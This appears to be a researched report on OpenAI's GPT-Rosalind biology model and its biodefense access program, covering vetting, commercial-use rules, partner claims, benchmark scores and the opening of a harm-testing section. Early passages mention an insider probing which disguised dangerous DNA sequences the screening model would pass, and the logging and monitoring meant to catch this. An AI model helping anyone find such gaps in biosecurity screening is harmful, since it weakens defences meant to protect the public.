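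The company also has to explain that its staff's activity could look a lot like an attacker's, because they would spend their days asking GPT-Rosalind about toxins and pieces of dangerous viruses. Worse, an insider could use the system to find out which disguised sequences it would let through. The company would want to limit who can submit sequences by hand, log every request, and have someone other than the users review the logs.

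A precise description would also help the company after approval, because OpenAI considers a customer's approved purpose when it reviews suspicious activity. A reviewer who sees requests to analyze toxin genes has more reason to consider them legitimate if the company explained in its application that its software would do this regularly than if it promised only "AI for biosecurity".

The company and its representative would then have to pass checks. The company would need API approval and, for the newest model, Research approval. Discovery might be enough for a first trial, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how its stricter monitoring would respond to a steady flow of dangerous sequences.

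The company would also need to protect its customers' orders, which may reveal unpublished research or trade secrets. OpenAI does not train its models on enterprise customers' data by default, but approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically include Zero Data Retention. Before sending any sequences, the company should therefore settle how long OpenAI will keep them. It should also have another way to review unclear orders in case OpenAI suspends its access. Otherwise, it would have to delay those orders or approve them with less scrutiny.

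### Can a sponsored tool have customers?

Even if OpenAI approved the company, it is not clear that the company could use its new tool in its business. On its help page, OpenAI limits API access to internal research tools and rules out customer-facing products and "external commercial applications". Yet OpenAI created Rosalind Biodefense for "operationalized biodefense tools", and in the launch post it says it wants to help create "products and interventions", not only speed up research. It gives the example of Fourth Eon, a company that screens DNA orders for others.

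If the company ran GPT-Rosalind internally and sent DNA manufacturers only written assessments, it would comply with the instruction not to give outside users access to the model through a product, API, agent or service. But selling those assessments still looks like an external commercial application.

Using GPT-Rosalind only to build the software would fit the rule on internal tools much better. The model could help the company's scientists find gaps in the list of dangerous sequences, design tests and write code, and the finished product would run without it. The product would also be easier to share, since a public-health laboratory could use it without applying for access to GPT-Rosalind. But it would lose the model's assessment of each new order, which may be the main reason for using the model.

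The biodefense form dates from June and the help page from November, so OpenAI may have written the later rule for ordinary customers without thinking about the program. But some of this tension already existed in June, when OpenAI required customers in its system card to limit the model to authorized users with a legitimate need, which would be hard to do in a public product.

OpenAI's published rules do not resolve the conflict. The launch post and the biodefense form contain no exemption from the ban, and the help page has no special rule for the program. The written permission a developer needs should therefore cover the finished service, including paying customers. Without such permission, the program can still support useful research and prototypes, but a developer could not count on running a defense that depends on GPT-Rosalind for every decision.

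### Who checks OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI has not published how many organizations have applied to Rosalind Biodefense, or how many it has approved or rejected. It says only that the "quantity of applications" prevents it from giving detailed feedback. It has not named the people who review applications or described their qualifications. It has not reported whether it has revoked any organization's access to GPT-Rosalind.

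An applicant who disagrees with a decision has few options. OpenAI tells applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and to contact its support team if the next step is unclear. Rosalind Biodefense applicants can also submit a revised proposal. OpenAI does not describe any external appeal process or any external audit of its approvals or of how well customers follow the rules.

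There are good reasons for OpenAI to do the vetting. OpenAI argues that as AI becomes more capable in biology, people who defend against biological threats need equally powerful tools, and that vetted access lets it provide them responsibly. In its action plan, OpenAI adds that these partnerships will produce evidence about how AI can strengthen defenses and inform the safeguards and rules AI needs. OpenAI also knows the model well and can see how customers use it, while an outside agency would need OpenAI's cooperation to see this.

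The objection is that OpenAI both profits from the model and decides who is safe enough to use it. Since October it has earned money from every ordinary customer it approves, and government partners can bring it large contracts and respectability. Even an honest reviewer at OpenAI can more easily overlook a weak security plan when the company badly wants the applicant as a customer.

For sponsored developers the incentive is less direct, because OpenAI pays for their use. OpenAI still has reason to prefer projects that bring good publicity, and perhaps to be wary of critics or applicants that work closely with a competitor. Refusing too many applicants also harms biodefense. That harm is harder for outsiders to see than a dangerous approval that leads to a disaster, because they might never learn that a good screening tool went unbuilt after OpenAI rejected the proposal without explanation.

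Banks also vet their own customers and make money from the ones they accept, but government examiners inspect how banks do this and can punish them for doing it badly. OpenAI has not described any comparable oversight for GPT-Rosalind. Outside groups, including the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, do work with OpenAI to test its models before release. Those tests measure what a model can do, so they can't show whether OpenAI gave it to the right people.

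OpenAI could let a similar group examine a sample of its approvals and rejections in confidence, including the security plans and any later incidents. It could also publish yearly totals of applications, approvals and revocations without naming anyone. The totals alone would not prove that its decisions were sound. A high rejection rate could result from careful vetting or from many poor applications, and an outside reviewer with access to the files could tell which.

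## What partners have reported

As of early December 2026, no partner seems to have published a measured result from using GPT-Rosalind for biodefense. When the program launched in May, partners described plans and early exploration. A news search and web searches pairing the model's name with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), CEPI, SecureDNA and SecureBio found nothing more concrete from the following six months. The searches did not include a separate one for Fourth Eon or systematically cover preprint servers, the medical database PubMed or the partners' own websites, so they could have missed a technical paper or a laboratory newsletter.

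The table sorts the public statements into intentions, reports that someone is using the model, and measured results, but the last category is empty.

| Organization | Statement | Who made it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon | "Excited to test" the model in DNA screening | Its co-founder | Intention |
| SecureDNA | "Using" the model for DNA screening | The Decoder | Report of use, secondhand |
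| Lawrence Livermore | "Examining" how AI tools can help develop countermeasures | A program director there | Report of exploratory use |
| APL | "Intends to integrate" the model into a protein-engineering platform | OpenAI | Intention |
| CEPI | Getting access to the model | OpenAI | Intention |
| CEPI | "Applying" the model to faster vaccine development | Buntz | Report of use, secondhand |

Journalists and OpenAI both made the work sound further along than the partners did. The Decoder wrote that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA "are using" the model, but Fourth Eon's co-founder was only looking forward to testing it. OpenAI described its first group of developers as already building applications with GPT-Rosalind. Where the accounts differ, the partners' statements are more reliable.

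### Fourth Eon, SecureDNA and function-based screening

Fourth Eon's function-based screening predicts what a piece of DNA would do. It is meant to catch orders missed by list-based software, which scores how closely an order resembles known dangerous DNA and flags it only if the score is above a set threshold.

Different DNA sequences can make the same protein. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and the 64 possible triplets stand for only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, plus a stop signal. Screening software can account for this by also translating each order into its protein and comparing that. It is much harder to catch proteins that differ in many of their amino acids but still fold into a similar shape and do the same job. A company could lower its similarity threshold to catch them, but it would then also flag many harmless proteins.

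Resemblance can also make a harmless protein look dangerous. CRM197, an ingredient in several licensed vaccines, differs from diphtheria toxin by a single amino acid, and that change makes it nontoxic. Software that only measures resemblance would flag an order for CRM197 as almost identical to the toxin. Function-based software should detect that the change disables the part of the protein that does the damage.

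To do this, the software has to predict a protein's shape and activity from its sequence, and the prediction can be wrong. Gary Abel, Fourth Eon's co-founder and chief scientist, said in OpenAI's launch post that the company's systems "analyze sequences and generate detailed threat assessments." GPT-Rosalind could presumably help with both tasks. The written assessment would save a reviewer time, but a language model can also explain a mistaken prediction convincingly, and a reviewer with 50 orders to get through may not catch the mistake.

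Small changes in the rate of false alarms also matter. If a manufacturer gets 100,000 harmless orders and its software wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to review 1,000 orders. Cutting the rate to 0.2% without missing more dangerous orders would avoid 800 of those reviews. Abel gave no such figures in May, when his company had not yet tested the model.

SecureDNA, a nonprofit that provides free screening software to DNA manufacturers, was probably in the first group of developers. The Decoder named it in its report on the launch, and the writer probably saw the full list of developers on the live page. However, neither the June nor the September copy of OpenAI's post mentions SecureDNA, and no statement by SecureDNA about the model has turned up. The Decoder also reported that SecureDNA was already using the model, but this is more doubtful because it made the same claim about Fourth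 Eon.

There were probably other developers too, since the surviving copies of the post seem to be missing part of the list. On June 3, the Miami Herald's *OpenAI's new AI offers defense against biological threats* reported that OpenAI had not published the full list of approved partners. The others remain unidentified.

### Lawrence Livermore's search for countermeasures

Lawrence Livermore, a U.S. national laboratory in California, combines AI, supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to design and evaluate medical countermeasures. If a virus mutates so that an existing antibody treatment no longer binds to it, scientists can use software to propose changes to the antibody, simulate which versions should bind best, and make and test only the most promising ones. They then use the results to improve the next set of proposals.

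Shankar Sundaram, who directs the laboratory's Bioresilience Incubator, said in OpenAI's post that his team was examining how AI tools could help scientists interpret data and existing knowledge and "identify stronger candidates". He also hoped the tools could connect design, simulation and experiments more efficiently. A language model seems well suited to that last task, although the supercomputer would still have to run the simulations. The model could read earlier studies, write code to compare the simulations with laboratory results, and suggest why a candidate did well in simulation but failed in the laboratory.

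Sundaram's statement is the strongest that any partner made in its own words, because it describes work already under way. But he referred to "advanced AI tools" without naming GPT-Rosalind, and concluded only that the work "may help strengthen" the scientific basis for biodefense. Buntz and the Miami Herald went further and wrote that the laboratory pairs GPT-Rosalind with its supercomputers. In the post, OpenAI had described Livermore's whole program, much of which does not depend on GPT-Rosalind.

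Livermore had also deployed OpenAI's technology before the biodefense announcement. If the lab reports a promising antibody next year, readers will need to know which model its scientists used, what they used it for, and how the candidates chosen with the model performed against those the scientists would have chosen without it.

### Mutant enzymes at the Applied Physics Laboratory

APL plans to use GPT-Rosalind to speed up the screening of mutant enzymes. Enzymes are proteins that make chemical reactions faster, and some could serve as medicines, for example by breaking down a poison in the blood. Natural enzymes are often too slow or unstable for this, so scientists change some of their amino acids and look for versions that work better.

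An enzyme has far too many possible versions for scientists to test them all. Each amino acid can be replaced with any of 19 others, so an enzyme with 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single changes and about 16 million possible pairs of changes. To test a version, scientists have to make the DNA, produce the enzyme from it and measure how well it works. Most changes do nothing useful or make the enzyme worse.

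*A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) showed how AI can reduce the work of engineering enzymes. The study was separate from APL's project and was done before GPT-Rosalind existed. Its system combines machine learning and language models with a robotic laboratory, and needs only the enzyme's starting sequence and a way to score each version with a number. The software chooses versions, the robots make and test them, and the scores guide the next choice.

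The team improved two enzymes in four rounds over four weeks and tested fewer than 500 versions of each, according to a summary by CABBI (2025), a bioenergy research center. One enzyme became 26 times as active. The other became 16 times as active, and its preference for the desired starting material increased 90-fold. APL could eventually report measured results like these.

The timetable also suggests that GPT-Rosalind would save more time by reducing the number of rounds than by speeding up data analysis. Each round took about a week, much of it presumably spent making and testing the enzymes, so cutting the analysis from an hour to a minute would make little difference. If the model chose enzymes well enough to finish in two rounds instead of four, it would save two weeks. OpenAI wrote that APL wants to "accelerate screening" but did not explain which part of the screening the model would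 do.

A single score also measures only part of what makes a good medicine. An enzyme that destroys a toxin quickly in a test tube may break down in the bloodstream or provoke an immune reaction. APL would need further tests to check for these problems, and a faster first screen would not shorten those tests.

OpenAI also listed "emerging biothreat characterization" among APL's purposes. That could include finding out whether a mutation in a pathogen's enzyme makes a drug less effective, which would help doctors choose a treatment. APL made no statement in the post, so the only account of its plans is OpenAI's one sentence about what the laboratory "intends" to do.

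### CEPI, the 100 Days Mission and Ebola

CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants the world to be able to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. It calls this goal the 100 Days Mission. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorization, which was far faster than any earlier vaccine.

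Much of the work needed to reach 100 days has to happen before an outbreak, because not every step can be done three times as fast. Volunteers in a trial need time to develop an immune response, and doctors need time to watch for side effects. Developers test a vaccine technology on related viruses, agree on trial designs with regulators, and arrange factories in advance. When a new virus appears, they adapt a vaccine they already understand.

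The Bundibugyo outbreak became a test of the mission. *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026), an update from IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the mission's progress, counts May 18 as day 1 and August 25 as day 100. Buntz dates the World Health Organization's declaration to May 17. OpenAI announced CEPI's access to GPT-Rosalind on day 12.

CEPI funded three vaccine candidates, each based on a different established technology. Developers had already used these technologies to make vaccines that showed promise against related viruses, including the Zaire and Sudan species of Ebola. Preparing in advance was meant to provide this head start, which probably left less design work for an AI model to speed up.

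By day 100 of the Bundibugyo emergency, CEPI was worried mostly about the steps after vaccine design. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, it appealed for $128 million in emergency funding and warned that late-stage trials would otherwise face dangerous delays. It added that disease surveillance and other public-health measures on the ground were too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout. CEPI was still planning phase 1 trials (the first small safety tests in people) in East Africa, according to a briefing that month (CEPI, 2026).

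CEPI aimed to get at least two vaccines to emergency authorization, according to its *Bundibugyo R&D funding appeal*. Most of the remaining obstacles were practical ones that no AI model could remove.

Trial paperwork may be an exception. Before a trial can begin, its organizers must write a protocol that sets out who can take part, what dose they get and how doctors will monitor them, and regulators must approve it. In a July report for the global health nonprofit PATH, *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*, Wairimu (2026) wrote that CEPI and PATH had assessed whether AI could speed up this writing. They began the project in late 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, so it must have started with other models. The project is evidence of what CEPI might want from AI rather than what it has received from this program. Faster drafting would also make a vaccine available sooner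 only if the protocol, rather than doses or money, was holding up the trial.

It is unclear whether CEPI has used GPT-Rosalind on Ebola. OpenAI wrote in its post that it was giving access to CEPI, "which is focused on its 100 Days Mission", and mentioned the Ebola outbreak as one of the threats the mission covers. Buntz went further and reported that CEPI was applying the model to the mission, including against the outbreak. He may have had information from OpenAI that isn't in the post, but OpenAI did not quote anyone at CEPI, and searches found no later account of CEPI using the model.

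### Collaborators outside the program

Several other organizations work with OpenAI on biology or biosecurity but were not named as partners in the May announcement. Los Alamos National Laboratory is the easiest to mistake for a partner because the launch post mentioned it, but only in a list of earlier collaborators that also included the American and British government institutes for testing AI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Los Alamos's work with OpenAI on protein and catalyst design, which Axios reported in April, began before the biodefense program, so its results would not show that the program works.

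The same is true of the university laboratories that OpenAI featured when it introduced the Academic Plan in October. They use GPT-Rosalind through that separate plan, and not necessarily for defense. The Miami Herald noted that OpenAI has also invested in two biosecurity startups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio. Investment alone doesn't make either company a participant, though either could have been among the developers missing from the surviving copies of the post.

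SecureBio is a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens and tests AI models for dangerous biological abilities. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit affiliated with OpenAI, gave SecureBio's detection team $17.2 million, according to SecureBio's announcement, *Building a three day early warning*. The grant funds a detection system, not access to a model, and the announcement does not mention GPT-Rosalind.

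SecureBio sequences all the genetic material in samples of wastewater and nasal swabs, a method called metagenomic sequencing, and searches the results for possible threats. Most pathogen tests detect only the particular viruses they were designed to find. SecureBio wants to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. Over the same year, it plans to extend its nasal-swab program to three more cities and raise its weekly output to 80 billion pairs of DNA reads.

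SecureBio expects to get faster mostly through better transport, more lab automation and faster data processing, not through new research. It already has an AI system that helps analyze suspicious findings, but a better one would not get samples to the lab any sooner. A developer who joins Rosalind Biodefense to build an early-warning tool could easily face the same problem.

SecureBio's target would be easy to check next year by measuring how long the system takes. Three days would meet the target, and ten would miss it. No named partner in Rosalind Biodefense has announced a comparable target for its work with GPT-Rosalind.

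### How much a testimonial can show

Abel's and Sundaram's statements still show that people with relevant expertise were willing to be publicly associated with the collaboration, and they identify tasks these people consider worth trying. Abel described a specific use in his own company's product.

The partners' reports can't show that the model made the work faster or better. Even a partner who had used it for months and liked it could be mistaken, because it is easy to remember the afternoon when the model found an important paper and forget the hours spent checking its errors. To know whether it saved time overall, the partner would have to record how long similar work took with and without it.

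OpenAI also chose which statements to publish. A company is unlikely to quote a disappointed customer in its launch post, and a small developer that depends on free access has a reason to soften any criticism. If 20 developers tried the model and two found it useful, readers might hear only from those two, and their statements could be true but still give a misleading picture of how useful the model was to the whole group.

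In its June action plan, OpenAI called for "credible measurements" that separate promising demonstrations from validated progress. It also promised to publish high-level findings where this would not help attackers, but gave no deadline. A December copy of OpenAI's product page describes the biodefense program without reporting any results. The page has a section headed "What our partners are saying", but the copy does not preserve the testimonials, which may include newer statements.

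OpenAI did report a measured result for an earlier project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In February, the two companies announced that an automated laboratory directed by GPT-5 had cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis by about 40%. This method makes proteins with the machinery of cells but without living cells. Buntz considered the cost reduction OpenAI's most concrete public laboratory result. He also pointed out that it can't be credited to the model alone, because the system included robots, access to the scientific literature and people preparing samples.

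APL could face the same difficulty if it adds GPT-Rosalind to a platform that already has other software and laboratory equipment. It could run the platform on the same enzymes with and without the model, allow the same number of laboratory tests each time, and compare the best enzymes from each run. Livermore could do something similar with antibodies. These comparisons take time and money, and a laboratory that mainly wants a better antibody may not run one unless OpenAI or another funder asks for it.

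The lack of published results is only weak evidence that the model has failed to help. Six months is a short time to get access, connect a model to a laboratory's systems, run experiments and publish a paper. National laboratories may also have to keep some biodefense work secret.

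## Benchmark tests of the model's usefulness

With no measured results from partners, most of the evidence for GPT-Rosalind's usefulness comes from benchmarks, sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. In June, OpenAI published results on four benchmarks for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and the general model it is based on, GPT-5.5. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored higher on all four, by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points.

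| Test | Subject | Pass rate, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Pass rate, GPT-5.5 | Average output tokens, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Average output tokens, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Designing drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% | 27,134 | 29,232 |
| GeneBench | Analyzing biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 16,721 | 24,270 |
| LifeSciBench | Applied research | 63.4% | 58.8% | 34,439 | 33,351 |
| Labwork Bench | Laboratory procedures | 63.2% | 55.8% | 45,391 | 47,951 |

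The pass rate is the share of tasks a model gets right on a single attempt. OpenAI gave no margins of error, so the smallest gap, 1.2 points on GeneBench, could be due to chance. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), published on June 30, describes a harder successor with 129 problems. On a test of that size, a gap of 1.2 points would amount to one or two problems.

### Drugs, data and laboratory procedures

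MedChemBench covers medicinal chemistry, the work of turning molecules into useful drugs. A model has to interpret molecular structures, predict how potent or toxic a compound would be and how the body would absorb it, and plan how to make it from simpler ingredients. It also has to weigh these properties against each other, because a change that makes a drug more potent may make it more toxic. GPT-Rosalind failed almost three quarters of the tasks, though OpenAI called its performance "industry-leading" in June. A chemist could use the model for suggestions but would have to check them.

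In GeneBench, a model analyzes a realistic dataset from start to finish, which includes checking the quality of the data, choosing a statistical method and correcting for any problems. OpenAI simulates the data, so it knows the right answer in advance. A task might be to estimate how much a gene variant raises the risk of a disease, using data in which the designers have swapped the labels on some patients' samples. A model that misses the swap can do every later step properly and still get the wrong number.

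Lex Flagel, a data scientist at the genomics company Gencove who reviewed problems for GeneBench-Pro, thought most agents failed on discrepancies of this kind because they were not cautious enough about the data. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours, while a model's attempt costs a few dollars. A model that is usually wrong could therefore still save time, but only if experts can check its answers much faster than they can solve the problems themselves.

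Labwork Bench tests a model's understanding of how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result. For example, a researcher might shorten the time cells spend in an enzyme solution, and the model would have to predict the effect on the yield. It might also have to work backward from a poor yield to the likely mistake. OpenAI says the data are proprietary, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data, but outsiders can't inspect the questions. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had its largest lead, 7.4 points, on this test.

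### Two different scores on LifeSciBench

LifeSciBench is the broadest of the four. OpenAI announced it on June 17 in *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) as a test of research work that requires interpreting incomplete evidence and deciding what to do next. It has 750 tasks by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or drug industry. A model can browse the internet but gets one chance to answer and can't ask for clarification.

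In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues describe a task about a patient with cervical cancer. The model receives measurements of gene activity across a slice of the tumor and must group them into four clusters, identify the main type of cell in each, and recommend one or two targeted treatments. It earns 10 points for recognizing that two clusters are tumor, another 10 for noticing that none consists of immune cells, and smaller amounts for naming suitable drug targets. The average task has 25 scoring criteria.

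An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the available points. By that standard, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. OpenAI reported pass rates of 63.4% and 58.8% in the system card, published the same month. Partial credit doesn't explain the difference, since the average scores Liu and colleagues found were still lower, at 57.6% and 51.9%. OpenAI may have used different versions of the test, another threshold or other settings.

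GPT-Rosalind completes 63.4% of the tasks experts set it by one measure and 36.1% by the other, so the two sets of figures support different conclusions about how far to trust it. The lower scores make a better case for choosing it over GPT-5.5, because its lead is 10.4 points on that measure and 4.6 on the other.

GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks, and GPT-5.5 passed 29.9%. On tasks that came with files or web links, their pass rates fell to 28.1% and 21.9%. GPT-Rosalind's lead therefore shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 6 when the models had to get evidence from a spreadsheet, an image or a sequence file, as researchers usually do.

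GPT-Rosalind improved on GPT-5.5 most in explaining biological mechanisms, designing experiments and critiquing evidence. It hardly improved in constructing exact outputs, such as a DNA sequence in a required format. On 109 tasks it typically earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the failed answers on these tasks are scientifically plausible but miss a required constraint or contain an incomplete calculation.

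### The 53.7% gain "per token"

A reader could easily take the 53.7% gain in "performance per token" on OpenAI's product page to mean that the model gets 53.7% more GeneBench answers right. The figure follows from dividing each model's pass rate by its average number of output tokens:

- GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 21.6 ÷ 16,721 = 0.001292 percentage points per token
- GPT-5.5: 20.4 ÷ 24,270 = 0.000841 percentage points per token

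The first result is 53.7% higher than the second, mostly because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 wrote less. Its pass rate was 1.2 points higher, a relative increase of about 6%. Its output was 31% shorter, which alone would have raised performance per token by 45%.

The same calculation reproduces the page's other three figures, which are 18.0% for MedChemBench, 19.6% for Labwork Bench and 4.42% for LifeSciBench. All four figures therefore describe GPT-Rosalind-5.5, not GPT-Rosalind-6. On Labwork Bench, most of the gain came from more correct answers. On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 wrote about 3% more than GPT-5.5, so its gain per token was smaller than the 7.8% relative increase in its pass rate.

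Shorter output makes a model cheaper and often faster. At the listed price of $25 per million output tokens, the output of an average GeneBench attempt by GPT-Rosalind-5.5 costs about 42 cents, and would cost 61 cents if the model wrote as much as GPT-5.5. But a saving of 19 cents is a poor reason to choose a model, because a laboratory that acts on a wrong analysis can lose weeks.

A model can also score well on performance per token by stopping early. One that wrote only 1,000 tokens per problem and got 5% of the answers right would score almost four times as high as GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but it would be too inaccurate to be useful.

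### GPT-Rosalind-6 and newer general models

OpenAI's October system card for GPT-Rosalind-6 again covers medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research. It has no heading for Labwork Bench, the test most favorable to the specialized model in June, so that test is no longer among the main results.

OpenAI's general models had also improved by then. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its new flagship, gave scores for that model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three tests with the same or similar names.

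| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 25.1% | 27.5% | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench | 58.8% | 63.4% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| GeneBench | 20.4% | 21.6% | Not given | Not given |
| GeneBench-Pro | Not given | Not given | 32.3% | 37.1% |

If OpenAI used the same version of MedChemBench throughout, the newer general models are far better at medicinal chemistry than GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The specialized training added 2.4 points to GPT-5.5's score, while the next general model added 22.3. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are probably also better at analyzing genetic data, since they scored higher on GeneBench-Pro than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did on the easier original. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still seems to be ahead only on LifeSciBench, by about three points.

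These comparisons are rough because OpenAI revises its tests. It first reported 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on GeneBench-Pro (31.5% in the more expensive Pro mode) and later reported 32.3%. The 3.6-point difference between 28.7% and 32.3% is three times GPT-Rosalind-5.5's lead over GPT-5.5 on the original test.

Still, an organization in the Discovery tier, which offers only GPT-Rosalind-5.5, might do better with GPT-6 Astra on chemistry or data analysis. ChatGPT Plus subscribers can use Astra without the vetting that GPT-Rosalind requires. Developers pay $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, twice the price of GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Laboratories can also use Astra through Amazon Bedrock.

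The scores also don't reflect that GPT-Rosalind answers advanced biology questions more readily than the general models do. The general models will seldom refuse questions from a team that designs ordinary drugs, but they may do so daily for a team that studies a dangerous virus, which could reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that answers.

For an organization with Research approval, the relevant comparison is between GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of each test. A higher score for GPT-Rosalind-6 than for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would not by itself show that the biology training helped, because GPT-6 Astra, which is not a specialized biology model, also beats GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on at least one of these tests.

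### Everyday laboratory work

On November 6, OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a study of how well they interpret the results of routine experiments. A wet lab is one where people work with biological samples. OpenAI's test, BioBasicsBench, consists of 100 tasks with raw experimental data. Figures in scientific papers usually show an experiment that worked, while people in a laboratory often have to make sense of blurry images, failed experiments and conflicting observations.

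OpenAI mainly compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that Astra improved on Sol but that models still fell short in some areas. Both are general models, so the comparison doesn't show what GPT-Rosalind's extra biology training adds. BioBasicsBench is still relevant to biodefense developers, because a diagnostic test for a new virus takes many failed experiments to develop.

An outside test suggests that interpreting results is easier than choosing the next step. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. It gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, withheld the laboratory's decision, and had the agents choose what to do next. It tested five general models but not GPT-Rosalind. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, effectively a tie on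 such a small test.

The agents met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying something but only 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, a compound that killed cells also set off an unusually strong early signal inside them, and nobody knew whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second.

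Reilly and colleagues then added a sentence advising GPT-6 Astra to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. Its score on the task rose from 20% to 75%. They gave it similar hints on four other decisions that no agent had got right, and it made all four correctly. They conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but do not reliably apply it.

That conclusion is plausible, but Reilly and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the hints. A scientist with a new problem would not know which evidence to point to. They also graded the agents against what each laboratory had decided, though another good laboratory might have decided differently. Their company, Gamow Labs, made the tasks harder when a model solved them too easily. It also offers to produce more such tasks for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that today's models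 need them.

Even so, the gap between explaining results and choosing experiments is large enough to matter to a biodefense laboratory. Cells take time to grow, so a badly chosen experiment can waste weeks that faster analysis can't recover. The laboratory might let a model analyze results and propose experiments but have its scientists decide the order in which to run them.

### Who made and graded the tests

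OpenAI created all four tests in the June system card and chose which models to compare, but outside scientists did much of the work on LifeSciBench. Tacit, a contractor, coordinated the paid experts who wrote and reviewed the tasks. A separate group of 453 reviewers then assessed the tasks, and 96.6% agreed that they were useful for evaluating models. Liu and colleagues advise readers to keep in mind that OpenAI developed the test and that its own models were among those tested.

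The LifeSciBench comparison included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 but no model from Anthropic. GPT-Rosalind had the highest average score, but Gemini outscored every other model on 214 of the 750 tasks, often ones that required an exact sequence or structure. A biodefense team that mostly needs such outputs has reason to try both models instead of relying on the overall ranking.

Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Research & Development World in June that GPT-5.5 graded the answers. GPT-5.5 therefore graded its own answers and those of a model developed from it. The grading criteria leave limited room for favoritism, since it is usually clear whether an answer names a particular drug target. OpenAI also had independent experts score a sample of answers to check the automated grades.

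Software can grade GeneBench-Pro by comparing each answer with the known result, so the test doesn't need a language model as a judge. OpenAI sent 82 of the 129 problems to outside experts for review, published 10 of them in full, and promised 50 to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Jiao said that parts of LifeSciBench, MedChemBench and GeneBench would go to outside leaderboards, where other developers could use them. She did not include Labwork Bench, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has its largest lead, so that test is the hardest to check.

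OpenAI presented MedChemBench in more detail on November 20, with a paper and a post titled *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* In April, the original GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% on BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. But leading models now do so well on BixBench that Liu and colleagues consider it mostly saturated, which makes it a poor way to tell those models apart.

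### From test scores to biodefense

None of these tests measures whether GPT-Rosalind helps anyone detect an outbreak earlier, catch more orders for dangerous DNA or develop a countermeasure faster. LifeSciBench divides its tasks among seven fields, including genomics, chemistry and clinical science, but none of the seven is epidemiology or public health. The "Assays + Screening" field covers experiments on samples and compounds, not checks on DNA orders.

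Some of the skills tested carry over to biodefense. A laboratory that looks for new viruses in wastewater has to notice contaminated samples and mislabeled data, much as a model does on GeneBench. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's low score there is a reason not to let it raise or dismiss alarms on its own. Its weaker results with attached files are another reason, since sequencing machines produce very large files.

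MedChemBench is more relevant to antiviral pills, which are usually small molecules of the kind medicinal chemists design, than to vaccines and antibodies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, is closer to vaccine and antibody work. GPT-6 models designed new proteins, and laboratory tests found evidence, across five targets, that some of them bound to their targets. OpenAI also had models redesign the parts of an antibody that attach to a target.

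This is stronger evidence than a written answer because the proteins had to work in a laboratory. But a protein may attach to a part of the virus where it does not stop the virus from infecting cells. Developers would still have to show that it blocks infection, is safe and can be manufactured.

Liu and colleagues recognize that a model can do well on tasks without improving research, and they recommend studying AI in working laboratories. Those studies would take time, but OpenAI could build a better biodefense benchmark sooner by adapting the LabBench method to past outbreaks. It could give a model the wastewater data and clinic reports available each day, withhold later data, and record when the model first raised the alarm. The benchmark would also need data from seasons without outbreaks, because a model that raised the alarm every day would detect every outbreak early but be useless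 to a health department.

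## Tests of the model's potential for harm

Because skill in biology can be used for harm as well as good, OpenAI tests its biology models for both useful and dangerous abilities. In June, OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High in biology and chemistry but below Critical. It therefore treated the model as able to give novices meaningful help with a known threat, but not to help experts develop a highly dangerous new one or complete the whole process by itself.

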